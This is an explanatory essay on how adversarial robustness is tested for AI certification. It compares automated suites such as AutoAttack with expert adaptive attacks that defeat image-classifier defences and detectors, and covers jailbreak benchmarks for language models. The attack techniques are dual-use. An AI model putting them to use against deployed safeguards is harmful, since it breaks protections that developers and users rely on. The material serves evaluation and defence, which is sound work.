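# Expert Adaptive Attacks and Repeatable Automated Attacks in AI Robustness Certification

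## What an attack test shows and what a certifier needs from it

Adversarial robustness is the capacity of a machine-learning system to keep giving correct or permitted outputs when someone deliberately manipulates its inputs. Developers and outside evaluators cannot determine this by reading a model's code, so they measure it by attacking the system and counting how often the attacks succeed. Much of the method comes from research on image classifiers, which has produced two ways of attacking. Evaluators can run the same automated procedure on every system, or a specialist can study one particular defence and design an attack for it. Specialists have broken many defences that had passed an automated procedure. A certification body still has reason to prefer the automated procedure, because its certificates are of little use unless another laboratory testing the same system would have reached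 the same verdict.

### An image classifier under attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a model gives a wrong or forbidden output. Madry, Makelov, Schmidt and colleagues (2017), in *cifar10 challenge*, published a network that sorts the 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes, such as "truck" and "frog". They had trained it on attacked images so that it would resist attack, and they invited anyone to submit altered copies of the 10,000 test images. Each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255, could change by at most 8, so a person would still easily recognise a truck in an altered image.

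The limit of 8 is part of the threat model, the stated limits on the attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides a threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In the CIFAR-10 challenge, the goal was to cause any wrong classification, and the 8-point limit defined the attacker's capability. A malware maker has the narrower goal of getting a malicious program classified as harmless. Attackers' knowledge changed during the challenge. At first they had the training code and the architecture but not the weights. In December 2017 the researchers released the weights, which gave attackers white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights, code and gradients and to the description of its defence. At the other extreme, attackers in the competition run by Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (*Adversarial Vision Challenge*)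 could observe only the model's final decision.

Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows everything about how the defence works, which security engineers call Kerckhoffs' principle, after a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography. A defender may keep a small secret, much as a cryptographer keeps a key, if he can replace it easily and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Carlini and colleagues concede that a limit on pixel changes doesn't represent most real threats well. They argue that it is still useful because it makes a claim precise enough to refute, and because a model that fails under so tight a limit will almost certainly fail under looser, more realistic ones. But a good score within the limit of 8 isn't evidence that the model can handle stickers, odd lighting or a rotated camera.

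### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after an attack. Its true value does not depend on any particular attack. As Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, define it, an image counts only if the classifier gets it right under every permitted change. Write $f(x)$ for the class that the network assigns to image $x$, $y_i$ for the correct class of the $i$-th of $n$ test images, and $\Delta$ for the set of permitted changes. Then

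$$R(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big].$$

The bracket is 1 when the classification is right and 0 when it is wrong. The minimum is therefore 0 if any permitted change, however obscure, causes an error.

Nobody can compute this by trying every possible image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), and if the attacker keeps to whole numbers, each can take up to 17 settings, from 8 below the original to 8 above. That gives about $17^{3072}$ candidate images, a number with some 3,780 digits. Croce and colleagues point out that the exact problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time. Random sampling is also unlikely to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials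 have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

An attack is a cheaper search. For each image it proposes one permitted change, $\delta_a(x_i)$, and the tester checks whether the classifier errs on it. Since that change is one member of $\Delta$, the classifier's result on it can never be worse than the minimum over all of $\Delta$. Averaging over the images gives

$$R_a(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta_a(x_i))=y_i\big]\;\geq\;R(f).$$

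The measured score is an upper bound on the true score. The difference between them is the share of images for which an adversarial example exists but the attack missed it. A successful attack proves a weakness because anyone can check the altered image, but a failed attack proves nothing by itself, because the score is the same whether no adversarial example exists or the search was poor. Uesato and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, call the difference the model's "obscurity" to that attacker. They contrast it with ordinary machine-learning tests, where the error on a test set is an unbiased estimate of the error in general. The bias in an attack test always makes the model look more robust than it is.

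The public leaderboard for the CIFAR-10 network shows how much an attack test can overstate a network's robustness. Most of its attacks use the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel most increases the model's error. A one-step attack changes every pixel by the full amount allowed. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps, recalculates the direction after each, and brings any pixel that exceeds the limit back within it. Restarts repeat the search from different random starting points.

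| Attack on the same network | Attacker's access | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| PGD inputs made on a second, similarly trained network | Architecture and training code | 63.39% |
| One gradient step | White-box | 55.55% |
| PGD, 20 steps | White-box | 47.04% |
| PGD, 20 steps, 10 random restarts | White-box | 45.21% |
| Best entry by August 2018 | White-box | 44.71% |

The network was the same in every row, so its true robust accuracy on these images was at most 44.71% throughout. The table does not show how far below that figure it lies. With 10,000 images, sampling error adds about half a percentage point of uncertainty in either direction. Testing more images would reduce that error but would not correct the overestimate caused by a weak attack.

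Testers can tighten the bound by combining attacks image by image. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, recommend running many attacks and giving the model credit for an image only if it withstood all of them. The combined score is never higher than the score under the best single attack, and it is lower whenever different attacks succeed on different images, but it is still an upper bound. For language models, testers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attack goals achieved. This measured rate is a lower bound on the rate a better attacker would reach.

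In formal verification, a program tries to prove that no permitted change to an image alters its correct classification. The share of images with such a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy, $R$. Where it is feasible, verification can prove that a model is robust on an image, which attacks cannot do. Croce and colleagues leave it out of their benchmark because the bounds are often well below the real robustness, especially for networks not trained to be verified, and because exact methods do not scale to large models.

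### Replaying, optimising and redesigning

"Adversarial testing" can refer to three quite different activities, and each of them ends in a figure with the same name.

The least demanding test is replay, in which the tester feeds the model a stored file of altered inputs and counts the errors. The CIFAR-10 challenge began in roughly this way: contestants submitted a file of 10,000 altered images and a short script scored it. The test involves no search, so two laboratories with the same file and the same model should get the same number. The weakness is that altered inputs are fitted to the network used to make them and may work less well against another. The challenge's organisers used the same one-step attack to make two files, one on a network they had trained to resist attack and one on an ordinarily trained network. The target network kept 67.25% accuracy on the first file and 85.23%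 on the second. A laboratory with only the second file would have concluded that the target network was very robust.

A fixed algorithm, by contrast, searches afresh on each system. It computes gradients from the weights of the model under test and uses them to produce inputs for that model. Its designers choose the algorithm and all its settings before they know what the model will be. The 20-step PGD in the table is one example. Another is AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no manual tuning. It is the procedure behind RobustBench, which *VanillaBench* (2026) describes as the most widely used standardised benchmark in the field. The inputs are new each time, but the strategy is one that worked on earlier models. Carlini and colleagues object to relying on such a strategy because existing attacks and their default settings come from experience with existing defences, and there is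 a good chance that they will work badly or fail against a new one. One common cause is gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples.

In an adaptive attack, a person, or conceivably a program, changes the strategy itself. Athalye and colleagues define it as an attack "constructed after a defense has been completely specified", by an adversary who uses knowledge of that defence and may do anything the threat model allows. If the developer later changes the defence, the attack has to take account of the new version. Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to scoring a model on held-out test data, which stops being a fair test once the developer has used the result to make changes.

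Athalye, Carlini and Wagner redesigned an attack for a defence by Xie and colleagues, which resizes each image at random and pads it with zeros before it reaches the classifier. A change that fools the classifier at one size and position may not fool it at another. Xie and colleagues had attacked their own defence by optimising against a small, fixed set of resizing patterns, and the classifier kept 32.8% accuracy on images that it had originally got right. They dismissed an attack over a larger choice of patterns as computationally impossible. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner carried out such an attack by estimating, at each step, the average gradient over randomly drawn patterns, so that the altered image would fool the classifier whichever pattern came up. Accuracy fell to 0.0%, even though they counted an image as broken only if the classifier got it wrong ten times out of ten.

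The attack by Xie and colleagues was also fitted to the defence, but much less well than the stronger attack. A certification rule that says only "perform an adaptive attack" would have accepted both, even though their scores were 32.8 points apart. Tailoring an attack does not always make such a large difference. On the RobustBench leaderboard, the accuracy of MeanSparse, a 2024 model, falls from 72.08% under AutoAttack to 68.94% when evaluators replace part of the model's calculation with a smoother approximation to compute the gradient. For several entries just below it, the leaderboard lists no figure lower than AutoAttack's.

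### What conformity assessment asks of a test

Certification is one branch of conformity assessment, a much older and broader practice. According to BSI, the British standards body, every industry sector uses some element of it, and it underpins trust and trade in products. The international standard ISO/IEC 17000, *Conformity assessment* (2020), defines it as a demonstration that an object fulfils specified requirements. The object may be a product, process, system, person or body. A specified requirement is a need or expectation stated in a law, such as the EU AI Act, or in a technical standard.

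Testing, in this vocabulary, means determining one or more characteristics of the object according to a procedure, and a procedure is a specified way to carry out an activity. Inspection means examining the object and determining whether it conforms, either to detailed requirements or, "on the basis of professional judgement", to general ones. A laboratory that loads a beam until it breaks is testing; an engineer who looks over a finished bridge and judges whether it is sound is inspecting. Certification comes after such work. It is a statement, issued by an independent body, that someone has demonstrated that the object fulfils the requirements. (Machine-learning researchers use "certified" in another sense, for models with a mathematical proof of the kind that formal verification supplies.)

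Certification is always a third-party assessment, so the assessor must be independent of the model's provider and have no interest in the model as a user. A developer that attacks its own model carries out a first-party assessment, which it can follow with a declaration of conformity. The assessment is still first-party if the developer hires a consultant who acts on its behalf and under its control. A buyer that tests the model before purchase carries out a second-party assessment.

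Running PGD with stated settings is clearly testing in this sense. A tailored attack also determines a characteristic of the object, but much of the work is professional judgement about where the defence might be weak, which is closer to inspection. The definitions do not rule out treating a tailored attack as a test, since a procedure may be more or less detailed and ISO/IEC allow opinions and interpretations in a test's output. However, they do not define how much of an expert's work a scheme must specify for it to count as following a procedure.

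A harder problem is that an attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Suppose that a scheme requires a robust accuracy of at least 46% on CIFAR-10 within the limit of 8. The Madry network passes under twenty-step PGD, which leaves it at 47.04%, but fails when the same attack is run with ten restarts, which leaves it at 45.21%. An attack can show that a model falls short of such a requirement, but never that the model meets it. If the scheme instead requires "at least 46% under this attack", a laboratory can demonstrate conformity, but to a weaker claim. Product regulators have dealt with tests that cannot be exhaustive before. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), from the European standards bodies, describes how this affected medical device software under the EU's former directives. Notified bodies, which member states designate to carry out third-party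 assessment, expected manufacturers to submit their whole quality system for assessment because, in their view, nobody can test software exhaustively.

The 46% example also shows that two competent laboratories could reach opposite verdicts on the same network merely because one used restarts. Metrologists call agreement between results repeatability when the same laboratory repeats the same test under the same conditions, and reproducibility when different laboratories test the same item by the same method. For PGD, repeatability depends mainly on the random starting points, and any setting the method leaves unstated can reduce reproducibility. Croce and colleagues check both to some extent: they rerun each evaluation independently of the people who submitted the model, and they report how much AutoAttack's result varies with the random seed. For certifiers, disagreement between laboratories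 has commercial and legal consequences. As CEN-CENELEC describe the system, accreditation bodies check whether laboratories and certification bodies are competent, and reciprocal agreements extend this recognition across borders, so a certificate from one country can count in another. If verdicts depended on the laboratory, a supplier could shop for a lenient one, and a supplier who had gone to a strict one could fairly complain.

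A certifier therefore needs an attack test that is repeatable and also resembles what a capable adversary would do, and it is hard to achieve both. With a fixed procedure, every supplier faces the same attack, results from different laboratories are comparable, and the cost is low because nobody has to tune anything. A fixed procedure also guarantees that an evaluation takes place. Croce and colleagues describe an earlier site, RobustML, which ran no baseline attack and relied on outsiders to submit evaluations, and too few came in. A tailored attack is more realistic, since real attackers do not stop when a standard tool fails, and Carlini and colleagues hold that an evaluation without adaptation is "of very limited utility". Once a fixed procedure is published, developers can also build defences that defeat it and little else, which is partly why the maintainers of RobustBench ask for outside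 adaptive attacks. But the strength of a tailored attack depends on who designs it and how long they persist. A supplier refused a certificate because of such an attack can at least inspect the adversarial examples. When the expert finds nothing, the certifier has a score that another expert might have lowered, and no standard figure to compare with those of competing products.

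## How a fixed automated attack procedure works and what it misses

AutoAttack, the procedure behind the RobustBench leaderboard, has no settings for the user to choose. Croce and Hein (2020) designed it this way in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* because they observed that researchers overestimated their own defences by tuning their attacks badly, and that even papers that tried to follow published guidelines could evaluate their defences incorrectly. Two of AutoAttack's four attacks are improved versions of projected gradient descent (PGD).

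### Choosing the step size

Each step of PGD tries to increase a loss, a number that measures how far the classifier is from being right. Where the threat model limits the change to each pixel, the step is

$$x^{(k+1)}=P\big(x^{(k)}+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L(x^{(k)}))\big).$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $\nabla L$ is its gradient with respect to the pixels, $\eta$ is the step size, and $P$ brings every pixel back within the limit. The tester has to choose $\eta$. Croce and Hein found that the best value differed from one classifier to the next and that a poor choice could make a model look much more robust than it was. With a fixed step size, the loss usually levels off after a few steps, so running PGD for longer helps little, and even a thousand steps may not test the model thoroughly.

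Their version, Auto-PGD (APGD), adjusts the step size as it runs. It starts at twice the pixel limit, which is 16 when the limit is 8, so a single step can move a pixel from one end of its permitted range to the other. In a run of 100 steps, the published formula puts checkpoints at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint, the algorithm halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. At step 41, for instance, it halves the step size if fewer than 15 of the previous 19 steps raised the loss. It also halves the step size if the previous checkpoint left it unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After halving, the search resumes from the best image found so far. Each step also includes some of the previous step's movement, to keep the large early steps from swinging back and forth.

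Croce and Hein tested APGD on 43 networks against six variants of PGD with the same number of steps. When all seven attacks used the standard loss, APGD did better than the best of the six variants on 32 of the networks. In most of the cases where it did worse, the defence had made the gradients so uninformative that very large steps, which amount to a kind of random search, worked better than smaller ones.

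### Choosing the loss

The standard loss is cross-entropy. A classifier gives each class $i$ a raw score, or logit, $z_i$, and converts these scores into probabilities $p_i$ that sum to 1. If $y$ is the correct class, the cross-entropy is $-\log p_y$ and its gradient is

$$(p_y-1)\,\nabla z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla z_i.$$

Suppose a classifier has three classes with logits of 2, 1 and 0, and the first class is correct. The correct class's probability, $p_y$, is about 67%, and the gradient is usable. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 doesn't change the classifier's decisions, because the order of the scores stays the same. But the probabilities of the two wrong classes fall below $10^{-434}$, which the 32-bit arithmetic of most networks rounds to zero, and $p_y$ rounds to 1. Every term of the gradient becomes zero, so PGD stays where it started. The network appears to withstand the attack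 perfectly, even though it is no more robust than before.

Something similar happened with a published CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues. Croce and Hein found that almost every entry of its gradient was zero until they divided the logits by a constant. The network classified 81.30% of unaltered images correctly. APGD reduced this accuracy only to 79.67% with the cross-entropy loss, but to 41.16% with a different loss.

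The second loss is the difference-of-logits ratio, or DLR. Write $m$ for the highest logit of any wrong class, and $s_1$ and $s_3$ for the largest and third-largest logits overall. Then

$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{m-z_y}{s_1-s_3}.$$

In the invented example, the formula gives $(1-2)/(2-0)=-0.5$, and multiplying the scores by 1,000 doesn't change the result because the factor cancels. The value becomes positive only when the classifier makes an error. The formula needs at least three classes, and the form that AutoAttack uses, which aims at one chosen wrong class, needs four. A certifier therefore could not run this component as specified on a program that sorts files only into "malicious" and "harmless".

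### Four attacks, one score

Croce and Hein chose the other two attacks because they search in different ways. All settings stay the same for every model and dataset.

| Component | What it searches for | Fixed effort |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Any error within the limit | 100 steps, one start |
| APGD with targeted DLR | An error towards one chosen wrong class | 100 steps for each of 9 classes |
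| Targeted FAB | The smallest change that causes an error | 100 steps for each of 9 classes |
| Square Attack | Any error, by random search on the model's output scores, without gradients | 5,000 queries, one start |

An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks. Suppose a classifier gets ten images right, APGD breaks images 1 to 4, and Square Attack breaks images 4 to 6. Robust accuracy is 60% under APGD alone and 70% under Square Attack alone. Together they break images 1 to 6, so the score is 40%. If Square Attack had instead broken images 2 to 4, the score would have stayed at 60%. The program runs the attacks in sequence and passes on only the images that have survived so far, which saves time without changing the definition of the score.

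Croce and Hein ran the set on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Of the 49 deterministic models, 48 scored below their published figures, 13 of them by more than 10 percentage points and eight by more than 30. One classifier of handwritten digits fell from a published 64.25% to zero. The other model scored 52.84% against a published 52.81%, which its developers had obtained with an attack that used 180 restarts and needed far more computation. The network from the CIFAR-10 challenge kept 44.04%, slightly less than the 44.71% that the best contestant had reached by August 2018. A procedure that is not tailored to a particular defence can therefore be more effective than attacks that individuals have worked hard to develop.

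The comparison is a little rough because some of the published figures came from only part of the test set, and Croce and Hein had to retrain some models themselves. It also compares AutoAttack with other attacks, not with the models' true robust accuracy. For one digit classifier trained for formal verification, the developers could prove that robust accuracy was at least 93.32%. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so the overestimate was at most 0.64 points. Most defences come with no such proof. Croce and Hein claim only that AutoAttack should be "the minimal test for any new defense".

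### Why RobustBench keeps two figures

The RobustBench leaderboard reflects that caution. Croce and colleagues run AutoAttack on every model, and in a separate column they report the lowest accuracy from AutoAttack or any other evaluation. The AutoAttack figure lets readers compare models under the same attack, and the lowest figure is the tightest known upper bound on a model's robust accuracy.

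A network by Xiao and colleagues shows why both automated and expert attacks are useful. Its developers reported 52.4% robust accuracy, and AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%. Croce and colleagues noticed that Square Attack, which uses no gradients, had been far more effective than the gradient-based attacks, a known symptom of gradient masking. When they reran it with 30 random starts instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.40%. This required no new algorithm, but someone had to examine the output and suspect a problem.

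The best-known figure is harder to use in a certificate because it reflects how much attention a model has received as well as how robust it is. A model that nobody has attacked further keeps its AutoAttack score. The listed figures are also far from final. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) assembled two other sets of attacks and ran them, without adjustment, on 45 leading defences from RobustBench. They obtained a lower accuracy than the best known at the time for 29 of the defences.

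### Where the procedure goes blind

Athalye and colleagues distinguish between gradients that are missing or wrong, gradients that depend on randomness at test time, and gradients that vanish or explode in very deep computations. AutoAttack's DLR loss and Square Attack handle some of these cases. For others, the maintainers of RobustBench decided that no standard evaluation was reliable enough, so they exclude classifiers whose gradients are generally zero, classifiers with a random component, and classifiers that solve an optimisation problem for each input. A leaderboard can exclude such models, but a certification scheme that did so would have to refuse certificates to whole families of products.

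Randomised defences, such as the random resizing by Xie and colleagues, make every gradient depend on a random draw. Croce and Hein tested some of these models, but with a modified procedure. They averaged 20 gradients at every step, cut Square Attack to 1,000 iterations, and dropped FAB because the images it produces lie so near the boundary between classes that a small random variation can restore the correct classification. All nine results were below the published figures, seven by more than 10 points, and one model fell from 47.6% to about 10%.

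These tests still needed judgement. For three variants of one model, Croce and Hein decided that the randomness had little influence, so they attacked one variant without averaging and reused the images on the other two. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues found that most defences that randomly transform the input are too predictable to withstand even ordinary PGD, a simpler attack. But Croce and colleagues warn that averaging gradients is sometimes not enough, and point out that robust accuracy needs a different definition when a model's answer varies from run to run.

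**Non-differentiable parts** remove the gradient. If a defence rounds each pixel to one of a few levels, a very small change usually doesn't alter the rounded image, so the gradient is zero. Square Attack can still search because it doesn't use gradients, but such methods generally perform worse. An expert can replace the rounding with a smooth approximation, as evaluators did for part of MeanSparse, but Croce and colleagues consider this hard to standardise because the right approximation depends on the part it replaces. Xiao and colleagues' network has a similar problem because its output jumps suddenly as the input changes, and FAB did not break any images when tested against it.

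**Defences that change at test time** run a series of calculations on each new input to adjust themselves or the image. To compute a gradient, an attacker must trace the effect of every pixel through the whole series, which is difficult and sometimes takes too much computation to be practical. Evaluators usually write special loss functions for these defences by hand.

**Input purification** regenerates the image before classification, often with a diffusion model, which adds random noise and then removes it over many steps. The long calculation and the randomness both make gradients hard to obtain. Earlier evaluations relied on approximate gradients and too few random draws. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review by an independent researcher, describes how Kassis and colleagues calculated the gradients correctly and sampled enough draws. The apparent robustness of diffusion purification then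 collapsed, including in versions that take a majority vote over several regenerated copies.

A detector, which is a second model that rejects suspicious inputs, can cause problems for AutoAttack even when the gradients are sound. AutoAttack counts an attack as successful when the classifier gives a wrong class, and none of its losses measures whether an image gets past a detector. A tester could run AutoAttack on the classifier and then count how many of the altered images the detector rejects. But a high rejection rate would be weak evidence that the defense can withstand an attacker who tries to fool both models at once.

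AutoAttack warns the user about some of these cases. Its developers added automatic checks in September 2021, according to a copy of the project's notes on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. Croce and colleagues say the checks warn the user when a model breaks one of RobustBench's three restrictions. They should therefore catch defences that are randomised, have zero gradients or optimise at test time, including purification that is random or involves optimisation. A deterministic detector with usable gradients breaks none of the restrictions, so the checks would miss it.

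A further warning appears when Square Attack brings robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level the gradient-based attacks reached. It caught the network by Xiao and colleagues, the only flagged entry on the leaderboard at the time. But the warning depends on Square Attack succeeding, so a defence that defeats all four attacks equally does not trigger it. The symptom is also ambiguous, because Square Attack was the strongest component, or tied for strongest, on all nine digit classifiers in the original evaluation, including the one with a proven accuracy of 93.32%. A scheme would probably fail some sound models if it failed every model with this symptom, but if it ignored the symptom it would have passed the network by Xiao and colleagues at 18.50%.

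AutoAttack can also miss weaknesses in models that satisfy all the restrictions. Talluri describes an attack by Guo and colleagues that targets what they call imbalanced gradients, where one part of the loss dominates the gradient and steers the search towards poor solutions. This attack outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

### The same attack from different libraries

Two laboratories can use the same algorithm and still run different attacks. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) summarise AttackBench, a project that tests the attacks themselves. They ran 102 attack implementations on nine networks, using CIFAR-10 and the larger ImageNet collection. For a fair comparison, they gave each attack the same budget and counted every pass through the network, whether for an output or a gradient.

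For each network, they plotted how accuracy fell under each attack as the permitted change grew, then combined the best results of all the attacks into a single lowest curve. An attack's "optimality" depends on the area between its curve and the lowest one, and 100% means no gap. The score is relative because the lowest curve shows only the best that these attacks could do.

The software libraries AdvLib and ART both include an attack called APGD, but on CIFAR-10 it scored 90.9% in AdvLib and 26% in ART. The 26% score means that the attack fell far short of what others achieved on the same networks, not that it succeeded on 26% of images. Cinà and colleagues trace such differences to details such as the number of restarts or the choice of loss. They also found implementations that crashed under certain starting conditions or mishandled the numbering of classes. A laboratory using the weaker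 version could report a much higher robust accuracy in good faith, even if it correctly named the attack it had run.

AutoAttack is less exposed to this problem because its developers distribute the code as well as the description, and RobustBench runs that code. But a test method that specified only "APGD, 100 steps" would leave out details that could change a verdict, so it would also have to specify the implementation and its version.

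### Fixed suites for language models

For chatbots, the nearest equivalent is a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts intended to make a model produce material that its safeguards should block. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* describes one such benchmark, part of the AILuminate family that the non-profit develops with companies and universities. MLCommons lists the benchmark's current version, 0.5, as a draft release.

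Testers first measure how a model behaves without an attack. For text, they use 1,200 prompts from MLCommons' public demonstration set, spread over twelve hazard categories. They then apply a range of attack techniques and grade the answers by the same rubric. The drop in safety under attack is called the "Resilience Gap". A hypothetical model that answers safely 95% of the time without attacks and 80% under attack would have a gap of 15 points. A model that goes from 60% to 55% would have a gap of only 5 points, though it is less safe in both conditions. A certifier would therefore need the score under attack as well as the gap.

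MLCommons tested 39 models and found none whose score under attack matched its ordinary safety rating. It withheld the models' names from the official text results, so another laboratory cannot repeat the test on a given model and compare its result with the published one.

In February 2026 the organisation followed this with version 0.7, a method for building the next benchmark. MLCommons (2026) states that version 0.7 is "not a Benchmark release". In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) argue that most existing jailbreak collections have no clear rationale for what they include. They argue that well-publicised attack styles dominate, and that nobody can show an auditor what a collection covers. They instead classify attacks by mechanism, such as disguising a request in an encoding, and assign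 every prompt to exactly one category. Developers then sample across the categories and generate the prompts with documented, controlled settings. Only the first of three attack tiers counts towards benchmark results, while the other two are for wider research.

The method of Maple and colleagues fixes much more than AutoAttack, which searches afresh on each model. Testers transform a set of starting prompts and send each one in a single, self-contained exchange, so the attack cannot build on the model's earlier answers. This makes the test easier to repeat and brings it close to replaying a stored file. It also leaves out attacks that unfold over a conversation and indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, comes closer to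 measuring an attacker's effort. It compares four leading models by how much it would cost to jailbreak each one reliably into assisting with chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

Two laboratories could use identical prompts and still disagree about the result. Checking whether a classifier has mistaken a truck for a frog only requires comparing two labels, but a person or an automated evaluator has to judge whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. MLCommons uses AI models as evaluators and found that an evaluator can perform well on average yet regularly fail on particular families of attack. It therefore recommends checking the evaluator separately on each family.

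## How experts tailor an attack to one defence, and how much more they break

An expert attacking a particular defence starts by reading its paper and code for reasons it might fail. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) recorded this process step by step for thirteen published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. Earlier researchers had usually published only the attack that finally worked, leaving out how they found it and which other attempts failed. Almost no developers tested their own defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020, yet Tramèr and colleagues still substantially weakened all thirteen defences.

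### Finding out why a defence might fail

Some clues are in the published results. One of the thirteen defences, by Verma and Swami, combines many small classifiers. Each answers a different yes-or-no question about the image, and together the answers form a code word for one of the classes. The developers reported nearly 40% accuracy even when the attack could change every pixel by half the range from black to white. A change that large can turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier should do better than guessing. The developers took the results as evidence of robustness, but the attack must have been failing.

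Athalye and colleagues had listed other warning signs two years earlier. A one-step attack should not beat a multi-step one, and an attack without gradients should not beat one that uses them. Random sampling should not find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. A larger permitted change should make an attack more successful, and with no limit it should always succeed. If a test result breaks any of these expectations, the attack is probably following misleading gradients.

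A defence's code often reveals why a standard attack fails. Verma and Swami's code mapped each small classifier's output to between 0 and 1 and took a logarithm, and the standard attack then took another. Rounding errors grow through these steps and make the gradient inaccurate. Tramèr and colleagues removed the mapping and the first logarithm from the version they attacked, and used a loss that handles extreme values better. Accuracy fell from the reported 57% to below 20%. It fell below 5% when they also targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, from five random starts each, and kept any successful image found along the way.

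Complicated defences can have simple weak points. A classifier by Li and colleagues uses three networks, random sampling, a separate detector and a score with four terms. Tramèr and colleagues compared the terms and found that only one differed much between classes. Attacking that term alone reduced accuracy to below 5% on both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. They also found that the digit classifier's output varied so much that it misclassified an unaltered image 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same image until it made a mistake.

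The expert also has to choose a loss that measures success against the whole defence. A detector by Roth and colleagues adds random noise to an image and rejects the image if the class scores shift too much. Roth and colleagues claimed that it caught 71.4% of attacks. An attack can do very well by its own measure and still be caught. PGD drives the model's confidence in a wrong class so high that the detector flags it as abnormal. Attacks that look for the smallest possible change produce images so close to the boundary between classes that a little noise changes the answer, and the detector rejects those too.

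Tramèr and colleagues gave PGD a different objective. They took an ordinary image $x_t$ from another class and altered the original image until its scores matched those of $x_t$, by minimising

$$\lVert z(x')-z(x_t)\rVert_2^2,$$

where $z$ is the list of class scores and $x'$ is the altered image. The classifier then gave the wrong answer with an ordinary degree of confidence. The detector caught 17% of these images when it used one kind of noise and 10% when it used ten. Once the attack also averaged over random draws of the noise, the detector caught none, which is fewer than the share of unaltered images that it rejects by mistake.

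In all thirteen cases, Tramèr and colleagues stayed as close as possible to plain gradient descent on the whole defence, and added complications only when a simpler attack had failed. An expert needs to know why an attack failed to decide what to try next, and this is easier to work out when the attack is simple.

### k-Winners-Take-All from start to finish

Among the thirteen is the technique that Xiao and colleagues used in the network that AutoAttack left at 18.50% accuracy. Each layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers, and an activation function decides what the next layer receives. The usual function sets negative numbers to zero. k-Winners-Take-All keeps the $k$ largest numbers and sets all the others to zero:

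$$\phi_k(\mathbf{y})_j=\begin{cases}y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest entries of } \mathbf{y},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a layer produces 5, 3, 2.9 and 1, and $k$ is 2. The next layer receives 5, 3, 0 and 0. If a slight change to the image raises the third number to 3.1, the next layer receives 5, 0, 3.1 and 0. After several such layers, the network's output jumps even when the image hardly changes. Xiao and colleagues intended this, because a gradient gives little information about a function that jumps.

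Tramèr and colleagues first looked for gaps in the published evaluation. Xiao and colleagues, who developed the defence, had relied on transfer attacks, in which the attacker makes altered images on a separately trained copy of the network and tries them on the target. They called this the strongest attack available to someone who cannot see inside the model. Tramèr and colleagues disagreed, because two networks with the same architecture can differ greatly internally. Even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of less than about 50% robust accuracy. Xiao and colleagues had not tried attacks that query the target itself for its scores or decisions, and they had run their gradient attacks for only 20 to 40 steps, without restarts.

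The first experiment was ordinary PGD with 400 steps. The loss fluctuated wildly instead of rising, and the attack seemed to find its few adversarial examples by luck. To see why, Tramèr and colleagues moved an image slightly in a random direction and plotted the gap between the correct class's score and the next highest score. The largest move changed the input by only 0.1%, but the plot was a series of flat stretches with abrupt jumps between them. The gradient at any point reflected only the current flat stretch, so it couldn't be used to predict what lay beyond the next jump.

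They concluded that the attack needed to know the general slope of a wider area. At each step they therefore estimated an average gradient from $M=20{,}000$ randomly perturbed copies of the image, in pairs that moved in opposite directions. Up to a constant factor, the published estimate is

$$g(x)\propto\sum_{j=1}^{M/2}\Big[\nabla_x L\big(f(x+\delta_j),y\big)+\nabla_x L\big(f(x-\delta_j),y\big)\Big],$$

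where $L$ is the cross-entropy loss, $y$ is the correct class, and each $\delta_j$ is random noise with a standard deviation equal to the permitted change of 8. The jumps largely cancel out in the average, and the underlying slope remains.

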